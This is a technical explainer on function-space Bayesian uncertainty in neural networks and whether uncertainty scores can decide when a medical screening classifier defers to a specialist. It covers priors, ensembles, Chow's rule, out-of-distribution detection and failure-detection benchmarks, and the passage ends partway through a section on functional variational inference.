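# Can function-space uncertainty tell a deployed model when to defer?

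## Uncertainty over weights, over functions and across an ensemble

Function-space Bayesian methods estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers before seeing any data, and then updates it on the data. Most Bayesian work on neural networks puts the prior on the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, whereas function-space methods put it on the network's outputs. Researchers hope that uncertainty will then rise on inputs unlike the training data, so that a deployed system can pass such cases to a person instead of answering them wrongly.

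*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) provides an example of the problem. It describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina and recommends how urgently the patient needs a specialist. One network turns the scan into a map of tissue types, and a second turns the map into a recommendation. On 997 patients scanned with the same make of machine as the training data, the system got 5.5% of referrals wrong, about level with the two best retina specialists in the comparison. On 116 patients scanned with a different vendor's machine, the error rate was 46.6%. Retraining the first network with 152 scans from the new machine reduced it to 3.4%.

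The team had trained five copies of the mapping network. Their maps of familiar scans agreed wherever the image was clear, but their maps of the new machine's scans differed strongly. This disagreement was a warning sign available before anyone checked the referrals. The paper mentions automated quality control as a possible use for such disagreement but doesn't develop the idea.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes the deferral procedure that most of this literature assumes. The model produces a diagnosis and an uncertainty score for each scan. The diagnosis goes through without review if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise the scan goes to a medical expert, so how well the procedure works depends on how good the score is.

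### From weights to a predictive distribution

Write $f(x; w)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$ on input $x$. Ordinary training settles on one value of $w$. A Bayesian treatment keeps a whole distribution. It starts from a prior $p(w)$ and multiplies it by the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, which measures how well the weights $w$ account for the training data $D$. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior:

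$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

For a new input, the predictive distribution averages the predictions of all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid f(x; w))\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid f(x; w_m))$$

We cannot compute the integral exactly for a realistic network, so the right-hand side approximates it by averaging the predictions of $M$ weight settings drawn from an approximate posterior. Suppose three draws give disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for a scan. The prediction is their average, 0.6. A single conventional network might also predict 0.6, but without any spread of predictions around it.

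A network's weights determine the function it computes, so a distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat the distribution over functions as the real object of interest. That seems right for prediction, because the weights matter to the clinic only through their effect on the network's outputs.

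### Why a prior on weights is hard to read

Different weights can give exactly the same function. Take a network with one hidden unit of the common ReLU type, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones to zero:

$$f(x; w) = w_2 \max(0,\, w_1 x)$$

The output is $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, both when $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$ and when $w_1 = 6$ and $w_2 = 1$. Under a standard Gaussian prior on each weight, the density is proportional to $\exp(-(w_1^2 + w_2^2)/2)$, which is $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times higher at the first setting than at the second. That ratio reflects no belief about the function, because both settings give the same one. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) makes the general point that if a quantity changes when the function does not, it is a property of the particular weights chosen to represent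 the function.

Reordering hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the function either. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) notes that the usual priors treat all orderings alike, so each peak in the posterior can have that many copies. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) analyze an even simpler network that can only compute straight lines through the origin. With $M$ hidden units, it uses $2M$ weights to express a single slope, and rescaling, sign flips, reordering and rotation of the weights all leave the line unchanged.

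Weight settings that compute the same function do not distort an exact predictive distribution, because they all make the same predictions. They do make the prior over weights hard to interpret. Finding the prior probability of a particular function would require adding up the prior over every weight setting that computes it, which is infeasible for a large network.

The prior over weights matters most on unfamiliar inputs, where the data constrain the output least. Suppose one corner pixel was black, with value zero, in every training scan. The weights leading out of that pixel never affected a training output, so if the prior treats weights as independent, their posterior is the same as their prior. If a new camera produces scans in which that pixel is not black, those weights affect the diagnosis. How much the output varies then depends on the prior variance, which someone probably chose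 by habit, and on how the later layers transform the signal.

A weight prior chosen out of habit can imply odd beliefs about the function. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, drew random functions from networks of 2, 4 and 8 layers with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights. As depth increased, the functions flattened towards horizontal lines. A builder who uses this prior in a deep network because it seems vague is therefore adopting a fairly strong belief that the output hardly depends on the input. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-LAPLACE*, object on similar grounds to the isotropic Gaussian, the default prior that gives every weight the same variance. They argue that it seems uninformative but encodes incorrect beliefs, such as that the weights are independent.

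*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) makes a reasonable case for a simple prior on weights, arguing that with a good architecture it induces a rich prior over functions, with sensible correlations between images. On this view, the induced prior may be hard to interpret, but it keeps the network's ability to learn its own features, which a prior borrowed from elsewhere might lose. Kobialka and colleagues also recommend a simple prior, the isotropic Gaussian. It respects several of the symmetries above, and they find that as a network grows larger than its task requires, the posterior over weights becomes more regular and closer to the prior.

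Both defences may well be correct about ordinary prediction, but neither gives the builder of a deferral system a direct way to specify how uncertain the model should be on a scan from an unknown camera. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), a review of the field, gives the complicated mapping from weights to functions as the reason for specifying priors in function space. A function-space method does this by defining a prior over the network's outputs at chosen inputs.

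### Four sources of a spread

The Gaussian process (GP) is the standard example of a prior stated directly over functions. It assigns a joint Gaussian distribution to the function's values at any finite set of inputs. A mean function gives the expected values, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Tran and colleagues use the popular radial basis function kernel, which with unit settings is $\exp(-(x - x')^2)$ for a single input variable. Under this kernel, the function's values are similar at nearby inputs and almost unrelated at distant ones. Before any data, the variance is 1 everywhere. After one noise-free observation at $x = 0$, it becomes $1 - \exp(-2x^2)$, which is 0.02 at $x = 0.1$, 0.39 at $x = 0.5$ and more than 0.999 at $x = 2$. Uncertainty therefore returns to its prior level away from the data, as it ideally would in a neural network.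 For images, it is hard to define what counts as away from the data, because distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two retinas are alike.

A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately from different random starts, like the five mapping networks above. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement is the uncertainty signal. The method doesn't specify a prior over functions or force the members to disagree on a strange input. They disagree if their different starts happened to lead to different extrapolations. How much the members share also matters. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) built ensembles for retinal screening by training five final layers on top of one frozen network. This takes much less compute than training five full networks, but all five members receive identical features. If the frozen network maps a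 strange scan onto the features of a healthy eye, none of the members can distinguish the two.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so running the same scan through the network many times gives different answers. The variation among those answers is the measure of uncertainty. Band and colleagues cite a result of Gal and Ghahramani that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximately fits a posterior over the weights, which is why the method counts as Bayesian. The number of passes depends on the available compute. Band and colleagues used five, and Jebeli and colleagues used fifty.

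The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. It treats the trained weights $w^*$ as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian there, using the curvature of the log posterior to set the width. In one dimension, a curvature of magnitude 4 gives a variance of 1/4, and a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.01 gives a variance of 100. Flat directions are combinations of weights that the training data and the prior barely constrain. To carry this over to predictions, practitioners commonly use the linearised network, which Cinquin and colleagues write as

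$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w^*) + J(x)(w - w^*)$$

where $J(x)$ holds the sensitivity of the output at $x$ to each weight. Gaussian weights then give Gaussian outputs, with covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$ for a weight covariance $\Sigma$. An input gets high uncertainty if its output is sensitive to weights that remain loose. The linearised network's mean is still the original network's output, which is convenient when the model is already in use.

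These methods differ in how they behave far from the training data, and good behaviour near the data does not guarantee good behaviour far from it. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six algorithms, including an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a GP, on three synthetic classification datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities roughly matched observed frequencies, but none of the deep-learning methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of evidence away from the training data. These tests cannot establish whether the same is true for retinal scans, and the researchers warn against generalising. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an ensemble will report high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs merely because it has several members.

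### Two kinds of doubt in one number

A spread of predictions still has to become a score. The usual choice is entropy, which for class probabilities $p_c$ is $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, measured in bits. With two classes it runs from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a 50/50 split. Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the members' predictions and $\bar{p}$ their average. The members can be separate networks, dropout passes or draws from a posterior. Then

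$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H(p_n)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Expected entropy is the average entropy of the ensemble members' individual predictions. Researchers interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels or the image. Mutual information is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the expected entropy, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities. Researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to tell which function is right.

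| Members' probabilities of disease | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The top two rows have the same average and the same predictive entropy. In the 50/50 row, both members' outputs indicate that the scan is ambiguous, and a third network trained on similar data would probably make no difference. In the row below, the members make opposite predictions with near certainty, so one of them must be badly wrong. More training data of this kind could resolve the disagreement.

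The bottom row is the dangerous one. If the scan comes from a new machine and both members have extrapolated to the same wrong answer, every score in the row is low. This is because the decomposition only divides up the uncertainty in the members' combined predictions, so it cannot detect a mistake they share.

Band and colleagues use total uncertainty, measured by predictive entropy, as their referral score, reasoning that either kind of uncertainty can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Jebeli and colleagues also include a much simpler score, one minus the highest class probability from a single pass. It requires no extra computation, and the more elaborate methods in their benchmark did not consistently beat it.

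### Measuring whether the signal works

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the known labels still apply. For example, Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained retinal classifiers on photographs from a Canon camera and tested them on photographs from a Nikon, using the same disease labels for both. Under semantic shift, the right answer is not among the known labels, as when a network trained to choose between three diseases receives an image of an eye with a fourth. The distinction depends on whether the known labels still apply, rather than how much the images change. Band and colleagues trained some models on eyes with at most moderate diabetic retinopathy and tested them on severe cases, which can show a type of bleeding absent from milder ones. This is also covariate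 shift, because the label "sight-threatening" still applies.

The most common measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. If two familiar scans score 0.1 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.8, the unfamiliar scan scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

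Medical papers also use AUROC to measure how well a model separates diseased from healthy eyes, which is easy to confuse with how well it separates unfamiliar from familiar inputs. Tang's figures measure diagnosis. When the camera changed from Canon to Nikon, AUROC rose from 0.940 to 0.946 for diabetic retinopathy but fell from 0.804 to 0.569 for haemorrhage. The Nikon images were also more often of inadequate quality (18.6% against 8.8%), so the camera may not be the only cause of the drop. Even so, the effect of the same camera change depended heavily on the task, which is a reason to ask whether unfamiliarity is the right trigger for deferral at all.

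AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. The miss rate at 95% acceptance, which papers call FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. If 12 of 40 scans from a new machine fall below that threshold and are accepted, the miss rate is 30%. A score can have a respectable AUROC and still have a very high miss rate. If every unfamiliar scan scores higher than exactly 90% of the familiar ones, AUROC is 0.90, but a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar scans also accepts every unfamiliar one, so the miss rate is 100%.

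Neither measure accounts for whether the model's answers were correct. To assess that, evaluators can use coverage, the share of cases the model answers itself, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases. For example, in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026), a classifier made 33 errors on 366 validation images from the public APTOS dataset, a risk of 9.0% at full coverage. Three of the errors were missed cases of disease. Deferring the 73 images with the highest predictive entropy cut coverage to 80% and left 14 errors among the remaining 293 images, a selective risk of 4.8%, with no missed cases of disease.

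Mardhani then ran the same classifier, without retraining, on a second dataset called DDR. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it caught, fell from 0.98 to 0.27. Mardhani again deferred the most uncertain fifth of the images, but selective risk fell only from about 40% to about 38%, and the model missed 519 cases among the images it kept. Deferring a fifth at random would have left the risk at about 40%.

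## Deciding what should make the model defer

Mardhani's uncertainty score barely indicated which DDR images the classifier would get wrong. Before looking for a better score, a builder has to decide what the score should detect. A model could defer because the input is out-of-distribution, because its answer is likely to be wrong, or because a person would do better.

These conditions often hold together, but in ordinary cases some can hold without the others. Tang's classifier for diabetic retinopathy did slightly better on the unfamiliar Nikon photographs than on the Canon ones, so deferring every Nikon photograph would have taken up specialists' time for little benefit. A familiar-looking scan on the border between two grades of disease isn't OOD, yet both the model and a specialist could easily get it wrong. A network trained to choose between three diseases may receive a scan of a fourth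 and assign nearly all the probability to one of the three. An uncertainty score computed from those probabilities would be low, even though the answer must be wrong and a specialist might recognise the disease at once.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to choose is by cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer to a given input is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of a wrong answer and $C_r$ the cost of a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer is always right and that a correct answer costs nothing. Answering then has an expected cost of $p\,C_e$, and deferring costs $C_r$. Deferring is cheaper when

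$$p\,C_e > C_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

This is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits to a 1970 paper by Chow. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the threshold is a 5% chance of error. For a scan with a 2% chance of error, the expected cost of answering is 2, which is less than the cost of a review, so the model should answer. If the chance of error is 20%, the expected cost of answering is 20, so the model should defer.

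Costs add up across scans, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost on each scan also minimises the expected total. In a batch of 100 scans, 80 might have an error probability of 0.01 and the other 20 a probability of 0.20. Answering all of them costs 480 on average, and reviewing all of them costs 500. Reviewing only the 20 harder scans, as Chow's rule prescribes, costs 180 on average.

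For a classifier, $p$ is one minus the probability of the most likely class. With two classes and a threshold of 0.05, the model answers "disease" when the probability of disease is above 0.95, answers "healthy" when it is below 0.05, and defers in between. The deferral range can be asymmetric. If a missed disease costs 100 but a false alarm costs only 20, the model should defer between 0.05 and 0.75. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a review cost that varies by input, which would suit a clinic where some scans need a nurse and others a panel of specialists.

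The rule has no term for whether the input is OOD, so unfamiliarity matters only as far as it raises $p$, the true probability of error. But a network supplies only an estimate of $p$, which can be well calibrated on familiar inputs and still be far off on unfamiliar ones.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer has an error probability of $q$ on this input, deferring has an expected cost of $C_r + q\,C_e$, and it is better than not deferring only when $p - q > C_r/C_e$. The table applies this rule to four scans, with invented probabilities and the same costs of 5 and 100.

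| Scan | OOD? | Model's error probability | Specialist's error probability | Expected saving from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camera, equally clear image | Yes | 0.02 | 0.02 | −5 |
| Familiar camera, borderline grade | No | 0.40 | 0.38 | −3 |
| Familiar camera, specialist also has the patient's history | No | 0.30 | 0.10 | 15 |
| Disease absent from the training data | Yes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 85 |

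A system that deferred every OOD scan would waste a review on the scan from the new camera and fail to defer the scan where the patient's history helps. A system that deferred whenever $p$ exceeded 0.05 would get both right. Its only mistake would be to defer the borderline scan, where the specialist is hardly better than the model. Avoiding that mistake requires estimating $q$ from records of how people do on similar cases. Many builders have no such records, so their practical question is whether an uncertainty score can estimate $p$.

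### Label uncertainty is not OOD uncertainty

Much of the literature has instead asked whether uncertainty can detect OOD inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that for ordinary classifiers the attempt is misconceived. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. OOD detection asks whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data.
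2. A classifier learns only to tell its known classes apart, so it has no reason to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.
3. The classifier's probabilities therefore express uncertainty about which known label fits.
4. That uncertainty can be high on a familiar input and low on an OOD one.
5. A threshold on it will therefore make mistakes in both directions, and a cleverer formula applied to the same outputs can't remove them.

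The probabilities sum to one over the known labels, so they cannot express "none of these". A small experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the claim about learning. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network classified the dogs as trucks, and its confidence was indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks, so no score computed from that confidence could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

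To show that familiar inputs can have high uncertainty, the researchers used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Many of the photographs contain objects from several classes, and human annotators had already recorded how many labels applied to each. The networks were more uncertain about photographs with several valid labels, which is reasonable. But uncertainty separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

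To check for low uncertainty on OOD inputs, the researchers tested 14 models trained on ImageNet or adapted to it, using ImageNet-OOD, images of textures, and photographs of plants and animals. They used four scores based on the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The average miss rate at 95% acceptance was above 60% for every score, and 66.5% for the highest class probability. Larger models did better. On ImageNet-OOD, a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, missed 77% to 82% depending on the score, while the largest model missed 45% to 56%, a rate that a clinic could still hardly rely on.

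The language test used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar test examples. On SNLI, a similar dataset drawn entirely from image captions, the miss rate (the share of unfamiliar examples that passed as familiar) was at least 95% with every score. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, miss rates were 83% to 88% according to the paper's table, but above 92% according to its main text.

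Scores based on features, the network's internal description of the input, have the same problem. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for how much the features normally vary. In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. This is a concern for any method that defines "far from the data" by distance between learned features, including in a GP kernel.

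Tim Rudner, an author of this critique, also built leading function-space methods. He is first author of the paper on function-space variational inference cited earlier, which the critique lists among the methods that use epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs, and he wrote the retinopathy benchmark with Band. But the critique does not directly test function-space methods. Its experiment on epistemic uncertainty fits a Laplace approximation to a network's last layer, and its points about shrinking posteriors and training on outliers are mainly relevant to how to choose a prior.

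Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, defend label uncertainty for one kind of OOD input, an input with no well-defined label. If several people have to label a picture of a radio as either a cat or a dog, they can only guess, and they will probably disagree. Suppose each of $S$ annotators independently chooses label $k$ with probability $p_k$. The probability that they fail to agree is

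$$1 - \sum_k p_k^S$$

With three annotators and two labels, the probability that the annotators do not all agree is 0.75 when each label has probability 0.5, and about 0.03 when one has probability 0.99. High label uncertainty would then be a sign that the question makes no sense for the input. However, it is hard to get a network to produce this uncertainty. In the paper's toy example, a network trained without outliers was certain almost everywhere except near the boundary between its two classes. It became uncertain away from the data only after it was trained on artificial outliers. The defence therefore shows what label uncertainty could mean in a suitably trained network, but it does not answer the objection to ordinary classifiers.

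### Predicting errors instead

A high miss rate matters for deferral only if the accepted answers were wrong. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may have answered many of the captions correctly. Deferring all of them would be the same mistake as deferring every Nikon photograph. A photograph with two valid labels is worth reviewing, even though flagging it counts against a score in OOD detection. But every dog that the network calls a truck is an error, and the score misses it because the network is confident, so the score fails at error prediction as well as OOD detection.

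Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging a monitor by the incorrect predictions it discards. In their experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that ranked highest on OOD detection was not the best at catching errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing by camera, also distinguishes OOD detection from error detection and treats the first as at best a rough proxy for the second. The target this implies, set out in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), is to accept correct answers even under covariate shift, and to reject both wrong answers and every answer to an input from a new class.

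*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a correct answer under covariate shift should not always be accepted, because a model should not generalise at all to some changed inputs, such as those with artefacts that invalidate the task. Error prediction handles most of these cases, because an artefact that hides the lesion also makes the answer less reliable. But it counts lucky answers as correct. If a smudge covers the part of the retina needed for the diagnosis and the model answers "healthy", it will usually be right, because most patients are healthy. A clinic might still reasonably want that scan retaken.

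*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) introduced FD-Shifts, the most thorough test of error prediction across shifts. The benchmark used six image datasets to compare confidence scores from four research communities that rarely tested against one another. The shifts included image corruptions, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better, and it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the confidence score ranks its errors.

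Two of the datasets show why a shift detector would be a poor trigger for deferral. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its shifted test set comes from cameras at new locations. For a convolutional network scored by its highest class probability, AURC (multiplied by 1,000, as in all figures from this benchmark) rose only from 62 to 70. Camelyon contains images of lymph-node tissue, and its shifted test set comes from a new hospital. There AURC rose from 10 to 143. A perfect OOD detector would flag every image from the new cameras and the new hospital, although AURC rose sharply only for the new hospital.

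The highest class probability, either from a single pass or averaged over dropout passes, was the best score or close to it on familiar test data and on every kind of shift except new classes. The figures below are for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

| Test images | AURC, highest class probability | AURC, Mahalanobis distance |
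|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14 | 21 |
| Unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70 | 158 |
| Corrupted | 69 | 83 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis distance, a leading OOD score at the time, did better than the highest class probability on two of the three sets of new classes and worse everywhere else. Across the whole benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues found OOD scores best mainly on new classes from well outside the original task. The results in both columns also get much worse as the shift grows. The highest class probability beats the alternatives in many of these comparisons, but that is far from enough to make it safe to deploy.

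If mutual information isolates epistemic uncertainty, it should have its largest advantage on new classes. But when the researchers computed both scores from 50 dropout passes of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, mutual information had a worse AURC than expected entropy on all three sets of new classes (227 to 223, 453 to 429 and 212 to 196). More generally, they could not distinguish the two types of uncertainty by where each score worked best. However, dropout is a crude approximation to a posterior, and the benchmark included neither deep ensembles nor function-space methods, so mutual information computed from a better posterior might still behave as the theory predicts.

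Rounding can also spoil the simple score. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer rounds many very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this reduced the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.949 at 64-bit precision to 0.859. A published method that beats a softmax baseline may do so only because the baseline's probabilities were rounded.

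Later work has mostly supported the main finding. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores, including many that FD-Shifts lacked. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at identifying errors on familiar images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. For detecting new classes, the best family of scores depended on the type of network and on how different the new classes were from the familiar ones, so it is hard to choose a score without knowing which new classes will appear. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* provides some contrary evidence. In it, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) report that their two margin-based scores beat existing ones when the evaluation includes familiar, covariate-shifted and OOD inputs.

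In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, detectors separated familiar from OOD materials with an average AUROC close to chance. But for every detector compared with random abstention, abstaining on the inputs it ranked as most anomalous typically left a lower error on the rest. A builder who looked only at AUROC would have rejected scores that had some use for deferral.

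The reply to Li and colleagues therefore holds for familiar inputs and many covariate shifts, where label uncertainty is roughly the right thing to measure, but not for new classes. Covariate shift makes new classes even harder to handle. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), a threshold on the highest class probability missed 84.8% of OOD images on average when the images were also covariate-shifted.

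### Combining error prediction with OOD rejection

Class probabilities can mislead on new classes even in a perfectly trained network. Suppose that among scans with a certain appearance, 95% show a disease missing from the training data, 4.8% show disease A and 0.2% show diseases B or C. The network was trained only on the last 5%, so it correctly learns that disease A accounts for 4.8/5, or 96%, of them. Its estimated error probability is 0.04, below the threshold of 0.05, so it answers "disease A", although the true probability of error is 0.952.

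Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, analyse this problem and derive the best possible rule for rejecting both likely errors and OOD inputs. In the notation used above, the rule is to reject an input $x$ when

$$C_e\,\bigl(1 - \max_k P_{\text{in}}(y = k \mid x)\bigr) + C_o\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > C_r$$

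Here $P_{\text{in}}$ describes familiar inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ describes OOD ones. The ratio measures how much more typical $x$ is of OOD inputs than of familiar ones, and the weight $C_o$ depends on how harmful and how common OOD inputs are. The rule reduces to Chow's rule when $C_o = 0$ and to pure OOD rejection when $C_e = 0$. Suppose deferring costs 5, $C_e = 100$ and $C_o = 10$. For a scan whose top class has probability 0.98, the error term is 2. If the ratio is 0.1, the total is 3, which is below the cost of deferring, so the model answers. If the ratio is 2, the total is 22, so the model defers despite its confidence.

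The rule requires $P_{\text{out}}$, which almost nobody knows. Narasimhan and colleagues substitute an existing OOD score for the ratio. The results depend on how good the substitute is, and a poor one can be worse than none. In their ImageNet experiments, half the test images were OOD, and the risk counted accepting one of those three times as heavily as a mistake on a familiar image. A combined rule that used a feature-based OOD score had lower average risk than the highest class probability on five of eight OOD sets and higher risk on three. The average risk fell from 0.241 to 0.145 on photographs of celebrities but rose from 0.325 to 0.378 on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult natural images.

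In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) also arrive at two scores, one for OOD inputs and one for errors. They show that three ways of stating the goal lead to the same class of optimal strategies, and they report better results than with leading single scores.

A more recent benchmark suggests that the gain is modest where it is most needed. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each score its own threshold and accept an answer only if both scores pass. Their measure is F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and gets right. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, using the highest class probability alone gave an F1 of 67.4 when the OOD images resembled the training classes, and adding the best OOD score raised this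 only to 67.7. When the OOD images were very different, the best addition raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the measure picks the best pair of thresholds after the fact. A pair can always match a single threshold by setting the other one so low that it rejects nothing, so two scores can never do worse than one on this measure. The paper also includes a fairer test, in which the researchers chose thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then applied them to handwritten digits. Two thresholds scored 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the OOD score alone and 24.4 for the highest class probability alone. Choosing the thresholds on the digits themselves would have raised the score to 31.9, so knowing which unfamiliar inputs would arrive would have helped more than adding a second score did.

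## Fitting a network under a prior over functions

Most of the scores compared so far came from networks trained only to fit their labels. That training does not encourage uncertainty about a scan from an unknown camera. Wang and Aitchison encouraged it by adding artificial outliers. Function-space methods instead train the network to fit the labels while keeping its outputs close to a prior at inputs that may have no labels.

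"Close" is hard to define here. An early and influential method minimised a quantity that is usually infinite, and much of the later work tries to avoid that problem.

### Measuring distance from a prior

Several of these methods build on variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with the best approximation from a convenient family. A common choice treats the weights as independent Gaussians, each with its own mean and variance, and training adjusts those means and variances. Write $q$ for the approximation. In weight space, training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

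$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term increases as $q$ fits the data better. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$. It is zero when $q$ and $p$ are the same, and it grows as $q$ puts probability where $p$ has little. The ELBO never exceeds $\log p(D)$, and the gap between them is the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so raising the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the posterior.

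For two Gaussians over a single number, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{(m_q - m_p)^2}{\sigma_p^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2}\right]$$

Shrinking a weight's variance from 1 to 0.04 without moving its mean therefore costs 1.13.

This penalty inherits the trouble with weight priors, because it can charge for changes in the weights that leave the function as it was. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, moved the comparison to functions:

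$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid f)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big)$$

Here $q$ is still a network with random weights, and each draw of the weights gives one function. But the prior $p(f)$ can now be a GP. The obstacle is that a function has infinitely many values, so neither distribution has a density in the usual sense. Sun and colleagues proved that the divergence nevertheless reduces to finite sets of inputs:

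$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big) = \sup_{X}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(X))\,\|\,p(f(X))\big)$$

The supremum is the smallest number that is at least as large as the divergence at every finite set $X$. Adding an input to a set can raise the divergence but never lower it.

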